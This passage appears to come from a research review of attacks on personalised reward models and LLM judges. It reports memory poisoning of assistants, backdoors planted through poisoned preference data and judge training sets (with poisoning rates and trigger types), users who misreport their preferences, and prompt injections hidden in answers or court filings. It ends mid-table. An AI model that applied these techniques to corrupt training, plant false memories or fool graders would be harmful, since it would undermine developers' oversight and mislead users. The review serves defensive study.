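GPT-5.5 stored almost every false memory but acted on only about half of those it later retrieved. Multiplying its rates of storage, retrieval and use (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) gives an overall attack success rate of about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest false memories but was more likely than either GPT model to use those it retrieved. A model that stores fewer false memories is therefore not necessarily less likely to act on them once they are stored.

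The researchers calculated that the whole attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of cases when the later request was related to the false memory, and in at most 1% when it was unrelated. For agent tasks, the range was 3% to 66% for related requests. Models used 60% to 89% of the false memories retrieved for those tasks. If a judge's memory behaved the same way, a false entry would distort scores on only one subject, so a developer who checked a random sample of requests could easily miss it.

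The attack also worked on the ChatGPT and Claude websites, succeeding in 24 of 25 cases on each. The researchers chose these cases from attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that the weakness exists in commercial products but doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

The researchers tested several defences that change the assistant's instructions. One used software to refine a warning against storing memories from outside documents. Another marked the start and end of each document and added a simpler warning. The table shows how often assistants that managed their own memory stored a false preference when the attack was adapted to the defence.

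| Model | No defence | Refined warning | Marked documents and simple warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 25.2% | 56.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Neither defence was best for every model. The refined warning held Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2% against the original attack, but the figure was 64.6% once the attack had been adapted, so testing only against the original would have been misleading. Assistants given the refined warning still saved facts when users asked them to.

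### Entries that look ordinary

An assistant can also store a false memory without being told to. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to its memory. It may follow an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save useful information, summarise a long conversation when it runs out of space, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The last is less relevant to a profile of someone's preferences.

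The researchers tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on 3,240 cases, running both on the language model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the false content in 34% of cases, and the content affected a later session in 17% of those. HERMES stored it in 67% of cases, and it affected a later session in 65% of those. With each type of attack weighted equally, about 5% of attempts succeeded from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

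Both agents used the same model, so the gap must come from their design. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. A personalised judge is more like HERMES, because it usually receives the user's profile with every request.

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model to screen incoming text. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. The other three caught between 23% and 52%, and two of them also flagged about half of the harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting the defences for memory attacks improved two of them modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

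These defences only partly worked because many false memories don't look like attacks. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with a visible pattern, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts or past experiences. This gap matters for user profiles because a false entry can be as plain as "prefers short answers", and no filter can determine from the words alone whether that is true. Dash and colleagues suggest recording where each memory came from and checking it before storage, but they tested neither measure.

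### How long a false memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed a single planted text through a series of tasks. The agent encountered the text once, in something it read during the first task, then carried on with ordinary work. The table covers 93 series whose tasks all belonged to one area, such as banking or travel. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna with each of five memory systems.

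| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Series affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |

Graphiti stored the text nearly every time but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, it had kept the whole text, but its search returned short extracted facts that omitted the planted part. Mem0 often lost the text earlier, when it reduced each session to a few facts. An attack tuned to each memory system did better, affecting 30% to 71% of the series.

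The planted text also spread within memory. An agent that acted on it might record what it had done, creating a second entry with the same false content. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved false content, at least some of that content came from entries created or rewritten after the first task. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies, so a developer cleaning up a user's profile would need to trace both where each entry came from and what the system derived from it.

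A long history offered some protection. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before each series of tasks from different areas. The planted text then affected at most 5% of later tasks, and none with Letta, but with Memora it still affected at least one task in 45% of these series. New users may be at greater risk, because a false entry makes up more of what the system has stored about them.

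The storage and retrieval rates in these studies could carry over to a reward model that reads the same kind of memory. How often the assistants acted on a memory is a poorer guide, because a reward model would use the memory to compare answers. Ordinary reward models already struggle with true profiles, and these studies don't show whether they would ignore a false entry or be misled by it. A planner might make a false entry more harmful by turning it into a clear criterion, since faulty criteria can change a judge's verdicts.

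### When a user gains by misreporting

Users have little reason to lie if their profile affects only their own scores, because a false profile gets them answers that suit someone else. But when a developer combines several people's preferences to train one policy, each person may lie to move the policy toward their own preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. The paper describes each answer by a set of features and each person, or labeller, by how much they value each feature. The answer's value to that person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it.

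One example has two labellers and two features, which could stand for detail and warmth. Answer a scores 1/2 on both. Answer b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Labeller 1 cares only about detail, with weights of (1, 0), and labeller 2 cares equally about both, with weights of (1/2, 1/2). The developer uses a max-min rule, which finds each answer's lowest value to either labeller and picks the answer for which that value is highest.

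| Answer | True value to labeller 1 | Value to labeller 2 | Value that labeller 1 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

If both labellers report honestly, the lowest values are 1/2 for a and 3/8 for b, so the rule picks a. Labeller 1 then pretends to dislike warmth by reporting weights of (1, −1). Labeller 1's reported value for a is now 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The lowest reported values become 0 for a and 3/8 for b, so the rule picks b. Labeller 1's true value rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeller 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

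The average true value rises in this example, from 1/2 to 9/16, but the rule no longer serves its purpose of protecting the person who does worst. Rules that maximise the average are vulnerable too. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest labeller reduces the average to almost zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

### A remedy and its cost

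The proposed remedy uses the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. Suppose three labellers give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.53 and the median is 0.5. If the third labeller exaggerates and reports 5, the mean rises to 1.9 but the median stays at 0.5. Reporting a weight below 0.5 would lower the median, which that labeller doesn't want.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the weights from each person's choices between pairs of answers. The method therefore considers the whole range of plausible medians and picks the policy that does best in the worst case. Errors in the estimates can still leave a small reward for lying. Apart from constants and logarithmic terms, the most a labeller can gain is

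κ · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeller and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the policies that training might produce. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person halves this limit.

The remedy makes the policy worse on average than the best one available. With k labellers, the loss is at most about

√(d / k) + k · √(d / n)

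again leaving out constants and a factor for coverage. The first term reflects the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from errors in the estimates, and it grows with the number of people. Going from 10 labellers to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each person supplies 16 times as many comparisons. That is a lot to ask of ordinary users.

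These guarantees also assume that the developer can adjust each feature without changing the others. Real answers often don't allow this, since adding detail usually adds length. Without some assumption of this kind, strategyproof methods can perform much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that can pick any of three or more options and gives nobody a reason to lie must always follow the same voter.

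### Counting only which answer people prefer

Another approach is to ignore how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that settles each request by a vote and records only which of two answers each person prefers. Exaggerating therefore achieves nothing. Voting for the answer you like less doesn't help either, because an extra vote can never make an answer lose. The paper proves that such rules are strategyproof if people's preferences follow the same kind of weighted sum as in the example above.

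The disadvantage is that a majority with weak preferences can outvote someone with a strong one. If two people prefer answer a by 0.1 each and a third prefers b by 1, the vote picks a, even though b would produce more total value.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also connect their results to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pools everyone's labels. If each labeller's weight is the same for every request, pooled training becomes equivalent to a random dictatorship in the limit where choices are deterministic. A random dictatorship picks one labeller at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody has a reason to lie.

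Ordinary training is some way from that limit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a slight preference for detailed answers would choose them only a little more than half the time. A labeller who always chose them would appear to have a much stronger preference. People can therefore exaggerate their preferences by being unusually consistent, even if they can only report which answer they prefer.

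### The cost of imitating someone else

A user might also try to pass as a different kind of person. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) analyse this for public subsidies, not AI rewards, in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*. In their model, a regulator watches how people travel, infers which of several profiles fits each person, and offers larger subsidies to those who need more persuasion to choose a greener option. A keen cyclist could get a larger subsidy by posing as a driver, but would have to travel like one. The net benefit is the gain from better subsidies minus the loss from acting against one's own preferences.

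In round t, the gain can be no larger than

R · √((t − 1) · D / 2)

where R is the difference in value to the imitator between the largest and smallest subsidies, and D measures how clearly a single choice distinguishes the two profiles. The limit rises with t because the regulator has more false evidence to learn from. If C is the smallest cost of imitation in any round, imitation cannot pay while

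t < 1 + (2 / D) · (C / R)²

Suppose C is half of R. If D is 0.05, imitation cannot be worthwhile in the first 10 rounds. If the profiles are harder to tell apart and D is 0.01, it cannot be worthwhile in the first 50. So a regulator that learns slowly is harder to fool, although it personalises less accurately. After those rounds, imitation may be worthwhile, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

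The researchers also ran a simulation based on travel choices in London. Imitators lost more than they gained when the regulator learned from their behaviour, but came out ahead when it believed the profile they claimed to have. The largest subsidy was only 90 pence, so there was little to gain. The analysis also assumes that an imitator keeps one false profile throughout, which leaves out more flexible strategies.

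If the same logic applies to personalised reward models, profiles built from repeated choices should be harder to fake than profiles that users write themselves. Someone who fakes their choices has to accept worse answers in the meantime, while typing a false preference requires no such sacrifice. The prospect of worse answers does not deter an outsider who plants a false memory, because the victim gets those answers.

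### Who receives the worse answers

The harm stays with one user if the developer uses personalised scores only to choose among answers for that person. The policy doesn't change, and correcting the profile fixes later choices. If the developer uses the scores to train a policy that everyone uses, other people may get worse answers too.

How far the harm spreads should depend on whether the policy also reads the profile. If it does, it can learn to give certain answers only to people with similar profiles. Otherwise it can't tell users apart, so it applies what it learns to everyone. Under GRPO, a user gains no extra weight by claiming to care ten times as much about everything, but they can still change the ranking by misstating which features they care about, as labeller 1 did.

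The memory studies measured harm in assistants whose later behaviour changed for only one user. None trained a policy on scores from a false profile. Kleine Buening and colleagues provide mathematical proofs about harm that spreads through a shared policy, but no measurements. Votes pooled from many users can also change a model for everyone, but they corrupt its training data rather than a profile.

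*Personalized RewardBench* measures how much a shared policy depends on its reward model, although it involves no false profiles. The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately with each of six reward models that scored answers without reading a profile. They graded the policy's answers against individual users' criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. Before this training, the policy averaged 0.14. Two of the trained policies reached about 0.33, but two others fell below 0.14, one of them to 0.08. The researchers used no KL penalty, so the differences may be larger than in ordinary training.

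## Poisoned training data for reward models and judges

A false training example, unlike a false web page or memory, changes the judge's weights, so the developer has to retrain or repair the model.

Each component that a developer trains separately adds a dataset to protect. An ordinary reward model has one dataset, its labelled comparisons. A steered reward model may also have a criteria generator trained on rubrics, a retriever trained on search results and a planner trained on users' histories, and each dataset may come from a different supplier. Most research so far is on poisoned comparisons.

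### What a wrong label does

In Bradley–Terry training, the size of the correction on a pair depends on the margin m, the score of the answer that should be chosen minus the score of the other. A correct label raises the margin with a correction of size 1 − σ(m), but if someone has swapped the two answers, the pair lowers the margin with a correction of size σ(m). At a margin of 1, these sizes are 0.27 and 0.73, so the correction from the swapped label is almost three times as large.

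The pull weakens as the margin shrinks. If a share p of the comparisons of one kind have swapped labels, the forces balance at

m = log((1 − p) / p)

With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model still scores the right answer higher, and the margin settles at 2.2. It scores the wrong answer higher only when more than half of the labels are swapped.

That limit applies separately to each kind of comparison, not to the whole dataset. Among 40,000 comparisons, 200 wrong labels scattered at random are noise. But if those 200 comparisons are the only ones that contain a certain signal, no correct labels counteract them, and the reward model can learn to reverse its preference whenever the signal appears. Ordinary test data doesn't contain the signal, so accuracy on it barely changes. Real models don't separate kinds of comparison this cleanly, but the example shows why a backdoor needs so little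 data.

### Early attacks on preference data

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as an annotator and wants a policy that answers any harmful request containing a secret signal. They simulated the attack by altering part of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often each reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

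| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no signal | 7B, signal present | 13B, no signal | 13B, signal present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

When 0.5% of the training data (212 conversations) was poisoned, both reward models preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the signal was present. The larger model was no safer than the smaller one. Their accuracy without the signal hardly changed even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

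An attacker can also do without a signal. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker could only swap labels and wanted the policy to write longer answers, which cost users more. Swapping a carefully chosen 5% of the labels in a safety dataset made the trained policy's answer longer than a cleanly trained policy's on 73.1% of requests, compared with 57.1% when the labels were picked more or less at random. The carefully chosen swaps raised the average length from 63 tokens to 86. They were also harder to notice, because they raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to only 9.9%, compared with 13.7% for random swaps, and lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety by only one point.

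*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest share of poisoned data that was enough for an attack to succeed. The attacker swaps labels to promote or demote chosen outcomes. On a safety dataset for a 7-billion-parameter language model, the attack succeeded almost every time with 0.3% of the labels swapped. That figure is not directly comparable with Rando and Tramèr's 0.5%, because changing the scores of chosen outcomes is a narrower goal than reversing how a reward model scores every harmful request. Wu and colleagues also attacked reward models for simulated robots, image-based video games and product recommendations, so the weakness isn't limited to text. Many of those attacks needed between 1% and 10% of the data. Defences designed for other kinds of poisoning did not work consistently, and in the safety setting they barely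 reduced the attack's success.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered someone who adds comparisons to a public dataset, such as a marketing team that wants a chatbot to praise its product. They tried to make a policy mention each of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, favourably or unfavourably. To do this, they added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to an Anthropic dataset of 44,000.

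The poisoned reward models scored the planted kind of answer above the original good one in 80% to 95% of cases, averaged over the targets. The clean reward model did so in 22% of cases on the Anthropic data but 65% on the Reddit data, so the Reddit result is only partly due to the attack. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72% for both datasets. The planted answers closely resembled the originals, and Baumgärtner and colleagues consider them hard to detect automatically.

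### From the reward model to the policy

Fooling the reward model may not change the policy. Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when they poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share that fooled the reward model. It appeared at 3% when they trained the policy for twice as long or limited the attack to one harmful topic. They also assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the developer reuses the attacker's requests when training the policy and never checks the labels.

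The main obstacle is that the policy writes its own answers. A corrupt reward model can favour a behaviour only after the policy has shown it. If the behaviour turns up in a share q of answers, the chance that at least one of n answers to a request shows it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Baumgärtner and colleagues sampled 32 answers per request, kept the one the reward model scored highest and trained the policy on it, then repeated the cycle twice. If the answers are independent, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of answers will be in at least one of the 32 scored answers for about 3% of requests, rising to 82% of requests if it appears in 5.3% of answers.

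Every attack in their study succeeded above that second rate. They counted an attack as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of requests by the end. This happened for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. Favourable mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers for ten of the twelve favourable combinations, while unfavourable ones were harder to plant. With one exception, attacks succeeded only when the reward model preferred the planted answers at least 82.8% of the time, so a slight bias was usually not enough.

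In that study, the policy had first learned from example answers that included planted ones, so it already produced some that the reward model could favour. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model rank the poisoned policies' answers, it chose few planted ones until these made up most of the answers available. The researchers therefore suggest taking the example answers and the comparisons from different sources. The evidence for this defence is limited because they did not train a policy with the clean reward model.

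In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning the example answers and the reward model's data, separately and together. Poisoning only the example answers gave the model a strong backdoor, but later training with a clean reward model suppressed it almost completely. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect on the policy, even at 5%. When both datasets were poisoned, the backdoor survived in all but the smallest of the four models, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

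This casts some doubt on the earlier threshold. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the example answers, although they state that their attack works without this. The two studies used different models, signals and measures of success, so the disagreement is unresolved. Either way, a developer who tests each training stage alone may miss harm that appears only when the two datasets are used together.

DPO removes this obstacle because its labelled pairs can include answers that the policy rarely writes. In Sanderson and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model, swapping the labels on 2% of the comparisons was enough on its own to make the backdoor work every time. Developers who use a judge to label pairs for DPO therefore have less protection against bad labels than those who use it to score the policy's own answers.

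Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their study because they consider it essentially immune to poisoned preferences. They assume that its scores come from fixed rules, such as checking a final answer. That reasoning fails when the scores come from a judge trained on human labels.

### Backdoors in judges

Besides answers and labels, a judge's training examples may include the request, a rubric, a reference answer and written feedback, and an attacker can tamper with any of these. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of such examples to train a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. The attacker poisons the judge's training data, trains another model to put a chosen signal in every answer, and enters that model in a contest that the judge decides.

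The researchers compared three levels of access. Someone who plants text on the web may get it into the training data but can't choose its label. A dishonest annotator chooses both the text and its label. An insider, or a supplier who publishes a poisoned judge for others to download, controls the whole dataset. With 10% of the data poisoned, the contestant's average score on 80 test requests changed as follows.

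| Attacker's access | Signal: a rare word | Signal: a writing style | Signal: a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1.6 → 1.2 | 1.4 → 1.3 |
| Text and labels | 1.4 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 4.6 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| Whole dataset | 1.5 → 4.9 | 1.8 → 4.0 | 1.8 → 4.7 |

Tong and colleagues' best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the data raised a contestant's score from 1.4 to 4.6 when the attacker controlled the whole dataset. GPT-4o-mini gave the same contestant between 1.6 and 1.7, so the high scores were undeserved. With the weakest access, two of the three signals slightly lowered the score, even though the researchers had poisoned ten times as much data. The threat from suppliers and insiders is therefore much better established than that from strangers on the web.

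The backdoor worked in judges built on three different models. It also worked in a judge that picks the better of two answers, but only full control of the data had a large effect, raising the attacker's win rate from 22.5% to 95%. Annotator-level access made no useful difference.

Side effects on honest answers varied widely. The judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini started at only 42.5%, and the attacks in the table changed it by anywhere from a 19-point fall to a 12.5-point rise. A developer might notice the largest falls, but with 80 requests and such a weak judge, smaller changes are hard to tell from chance.

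For a steered reward model, the most important test placed the signal in the rubric or the request instead of the answer. When the attacker had full control of the data, a signal in the rubric raised the average score from 1.5 to 4.4, and a signal in the request raised it to 3.8. A developer who screens only the answers would miss both. Placing a signal in the rubric differs from a hostile rubric edit, which changes the stated criteria and works on an unaltered judge.

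The effect on training would depend on where the signal is. A signal in the rubric raises the scores of all the answers to that request, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. If the signal is in one answer, that answer scores higher than the others in its group, so training would make the policy produce the signal more often, but only after the policy had first produced it by chance. Tong and colleagues' contestant produced it every time because they had trained it to. They did not train a policy on the judge's scores, so it is unknown how often a policy would find such a signal.

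They also attacked a reranker, the part of a retriever that orders search results. After they poisoned 10% of its training passages, it ranked a marked document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, up from 0.7%. This is the closest evidence on poisoning a retriever's training data. A backdoored reranker would put a marked document at the top whatever it contained, whereas the planted documents in studies of fact-checkers had to compete for a place in the results.

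### Merging two judges

Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on the judge with the rare-word backdoor and full data access. In one they gave it five worked examples with reasons before each verdict. In another they continued its training on clean data. The third was model merging, which averages the weights of two models built on the same base:

merged weights = ½ · (weights of judge A) + ½ · (weights of judge B)

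Judge A scored single answers and judge B compared pairs. Developers already merge such judges to get one that can do both.

| Repair | Undeserved top scores | Average score | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.9 | 45.0% |
| Worked examples | 75.0% | 4.7 | 25.0% |
| More training on clean data | 6.3% | 2.8 | 35.0% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 1.6 | 53.8% |

Merging removed the backdoor and was the only repair that raised agreement with GPT-4o-mini. It takes almost no compute and needs no clean data, which a developer who distrusts a dataset may not have.

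It is less clear why merging worked so well. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research in which averaging diluted the weight changes that carry a backdoor. Dilution is easy to understand when one of the two models is clean, but both of these judges were poisoned. The published defence results cover only the rare-word signal and an attacker who did not prepare for merging. Anyone who relies on merging should first test it against other kinds of signal.

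### One user's votes

Unlike annotators and suppliers, ordinary users have no official role in training. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what such a user could do with only requests and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on answers the model writes.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 votes. An attacker cast 200 of them to teach the model a false statement about an invented animal. Before training, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time in multiple-choice questions. Afterwards, it picked it 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. The change affected all users, and the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

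The same number of votes made the model choose a false financial headline 81% of the time, up from 34%, and write code with a known security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

Open-ended answers about facts were much harder to change. With up to 5,000 votes, up to 40% of them hostile, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. With 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Multiple-choice results therefore overstate the effect a user would see in ordinary conversation. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has, such as writing careless code, is easier than teaching it a new fact.

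The main results used KTO, a training method that learns from single votes. The effect was much weaker with DPO and the same amount of hostile data, with the false choice appearing in only 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods comparable.

The experiment also assumes that a company trains directly on users' votes, keeps hundreds from one account and doesn't filter out odd requests. The researchers simulated the votes and did not test a commercial product, which may have safeguards they couldn't see. They also didn't use a separate reward model. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up clicks as a reward shows that companies do train on such data, but not that one account could have this much influence.

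A larger company can't count on honest users to outvote the attacker. When 100 hostile votes were mixed with 10,000 others, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile votes, not their share. This makes sense because votes on unrelated subjects don't contradict a false claim about one subject. A cap on how many votes each account contributes to any one subject would address this directly, though Hillel and colleagues did not test one.

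### Limiting the harm from unknown labels

A developer rarely knows which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO that doesn't need to know. It relies on a property visible in the earlier example, where the correct label pushed up with a force of 0.27 and the wrong one pulled down with 0.73. The two always add up to 1, whatever the margin. The total effect of swapping a label therefore depends only on how different the two answers are, and a developer can calculate it before training:

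sᵢ = β · ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the difference between the numerical features of the two answers in pair i, and β is DPO's usual constant. If the developer expects at most K false labels, the method drops the K pairs with the highest scores. A softer version keeps those pairs but reduces their weight.

However, most of the dropped pairs may be honest, and they are the ones with the most influence on training. Suppose that at most 10 of 1,000 pairs have false labels, that ten pairs have a score of 1, and that the next-highest score is 0.4. Without a defence, false labels can shift the average training step by at most 10 × 1 / 1,000 = 0.010. After trimming the ten top-scoring pairs, the remaining false labels can shift it by at most 10 × 0.4 / 990 = 0.004. But by the paper's general bound, losing those ten pairs can also shift the step by up to (10 × 0.4 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.014. The guaranteed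 limit on the total shift is then 0.018, which is higher than the 0.010 limit without a defence.

The real loss from dropping honest pairs may be far below this bound, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank methods. The evidence for trimming therefore comes from their experiments on three preference datasets, where trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. The proofs cover only a simple class of policies, and the tests on small neural networks are preliminary.

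### Looking for a backdoor after training

Another option is to inspect the finished model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to do this without running the suspect model, which could be risky. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted base model and often picks out part of the secret phrase as the top candidate from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word pieces. Most judges are fine-tuned language models, so the method might work on them, but it still needs to be tested on a poisoned judge.

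A search for a phrase may also miss signals that aren't phrases. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) tied a backdoor to angry language in violent requests. Angry wording that the model had not seen in training also triggered the backdoor, and did so more reliably than in attacks built on fixed phrases. They used DPO without a separate reward model, so the study shows that a policy can learn such a signal from poisoned comparisons, but it doesn't test whether a judge would.

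*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a reward model's internal activity while it scores answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many separate features, makes unusual patterns easier to see. A small classifier then flags inputs that appear to have reversed the model's preference. The method can also suppress the suspicious features without retraining, and the paper reports far fewer wrong preferences as a result. The tests included backdoors of the kind that Rando and Tramèr planted. But the classifier learns from examples of altered inputs, so a developer who doesn't know what the signal looks like may lack suitable training examples.

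A cheaper check looks only at scores. *Bait* (2026) deals with customers who supply a harmful reward function to a training service. The service adds answers that it knows to be harmful to each group and calculates

δ = average reward of the known harmful answers − average reward of the policy's answers

If the harmful answers average 0.8 and the policy's answers average 0.3, δ is 0.5, and the service penalises learning from that group. The same check should expose a reward model that always favours harm. It would probably miss a backdoor on any request that doesn't contain the trigger.

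### Criteria generators

No published study appears to have poisoned the training data of a criteria generator. The closest work, by Qin and colleagues, tested generators that nobody had tampered with. A test of a poisoned generator would need a baseline like theirs to distinguish sabotage from ordinary mistakes.

With existing training methods, bad labels can lead to bad rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara's C2 system uses preference labels to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. If someone swaps a label, a misleading rubric can pass as a good example, and both the generator and the judge learn from it. Kawabata and Sugawara tested C2 with poor rubrics, but they assumed the labels were correct. Public collections of rubrics carry the same risk as the public comparisons in Baumgärtner and colleagues' study, and they are harder to check because a rubric has no single label.

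## Answers that instruct or fool the judge

Even if a developer protects the training data, the rubric, the evidence and the user profile, the judge still has to read the answer. The answer comes from the policy during training, and may come from a person with something to gain in a contest or an automated review.

The notation r(x, y | c, e, u) separates the answer y from the criteria c, but the judge receives them as one continuous text. A language model processes all of that text in the same way, with no fixed boundary between instructions and material to assess. Models learn this distinction from training examples, so they can fail to apply it. When they do, a sentence in the answer that resembles a grading instruction can influence the verdict much as a line in the rubric would.

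An answer can also mislead a judge without giving it instructions. Some judges accept a lone punctuation mark as a correct solution, and some accept an agent's claim to have finished a task when the record shows otherwise. Misleading answers need a different defence from injected instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a filter can recognise injected instructions by their command-like wording, while detecting misleading content requires comparing several models' verdicts.

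### Instructions inside an answer

*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions to AI systems in filings to a Connecticut court. A court employee noticed odd white space and found the nearly invisible text. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect, but the judge condemned the attempt in a decision on sanctions. The plaintiff called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems.

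Laboratory tests give a better idea of how often such attempts work. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) tested four attacks on five judges, using 50 items from each of four tasks. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* correctly quotes a success rate of 73.8% from this paper, but that is the highest of its 20 results. The strongest attack, which an automated search had tuned using the judge's own feedback, achieved that rate against a small judge, Gemma-3-4B. The four attacks succeeded 29% to 46% of the time against GPT-4 and 25% to 43% against Claude 3 Opus, both of which are now old models.

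An attack counted as a success if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict. The strongest attack changed Gemma-3-4B's verdict in at most 36% of cases, about half the headline success rate.

The headline rate also seems to combine two kinds of attacker. Averaged over all judges and tasks, attackers who could only submit text succeeded 36% to 53% of the time, depending on the attack, while those who could alter the judge's instructions succeeded 47% to 69% of the time. The lower range is the relevant one for a policy in training, because it can write only the answer.

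*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested attacks on two 3-billion-parameter judges that chose the better of two answers. A plain instruction to pick the attacker's answer changed about 5% of verdicts, whereas plain instructions succeeded 30% to 67% of the time in the five-judge study. Text optimised against the judge's output probabilities changed 31% to 32% of verdicts. Random text of the same length changed only 1% to 2%, so extra words alone don't explain the effect.

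One likely reason for the gap is that reversing a choice between two answers is harder than moving a score by two points. Success rates also depend on the judge and the test data. The survey reports rates of 89% to 99% for JudgeDeceiver, an earlier optimised attack, but Maloyan and colleagues got only 23% to 24% with it on their two judges.

### The wording around the answer

The survey also reports that a judge's prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds the answer, can shift the judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. This figure comes from *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where results for individual attacks vary even more.

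In this test, a judge compared a good reference translation with a poor one that contained an injection. The table shows how often each judge failed to choose the good translation under one of the attacks. Arena-Hard and Google Vertex are widely used templates that, unlike the short template, include criteria and ask for an explanation.

| Judge | Short template | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
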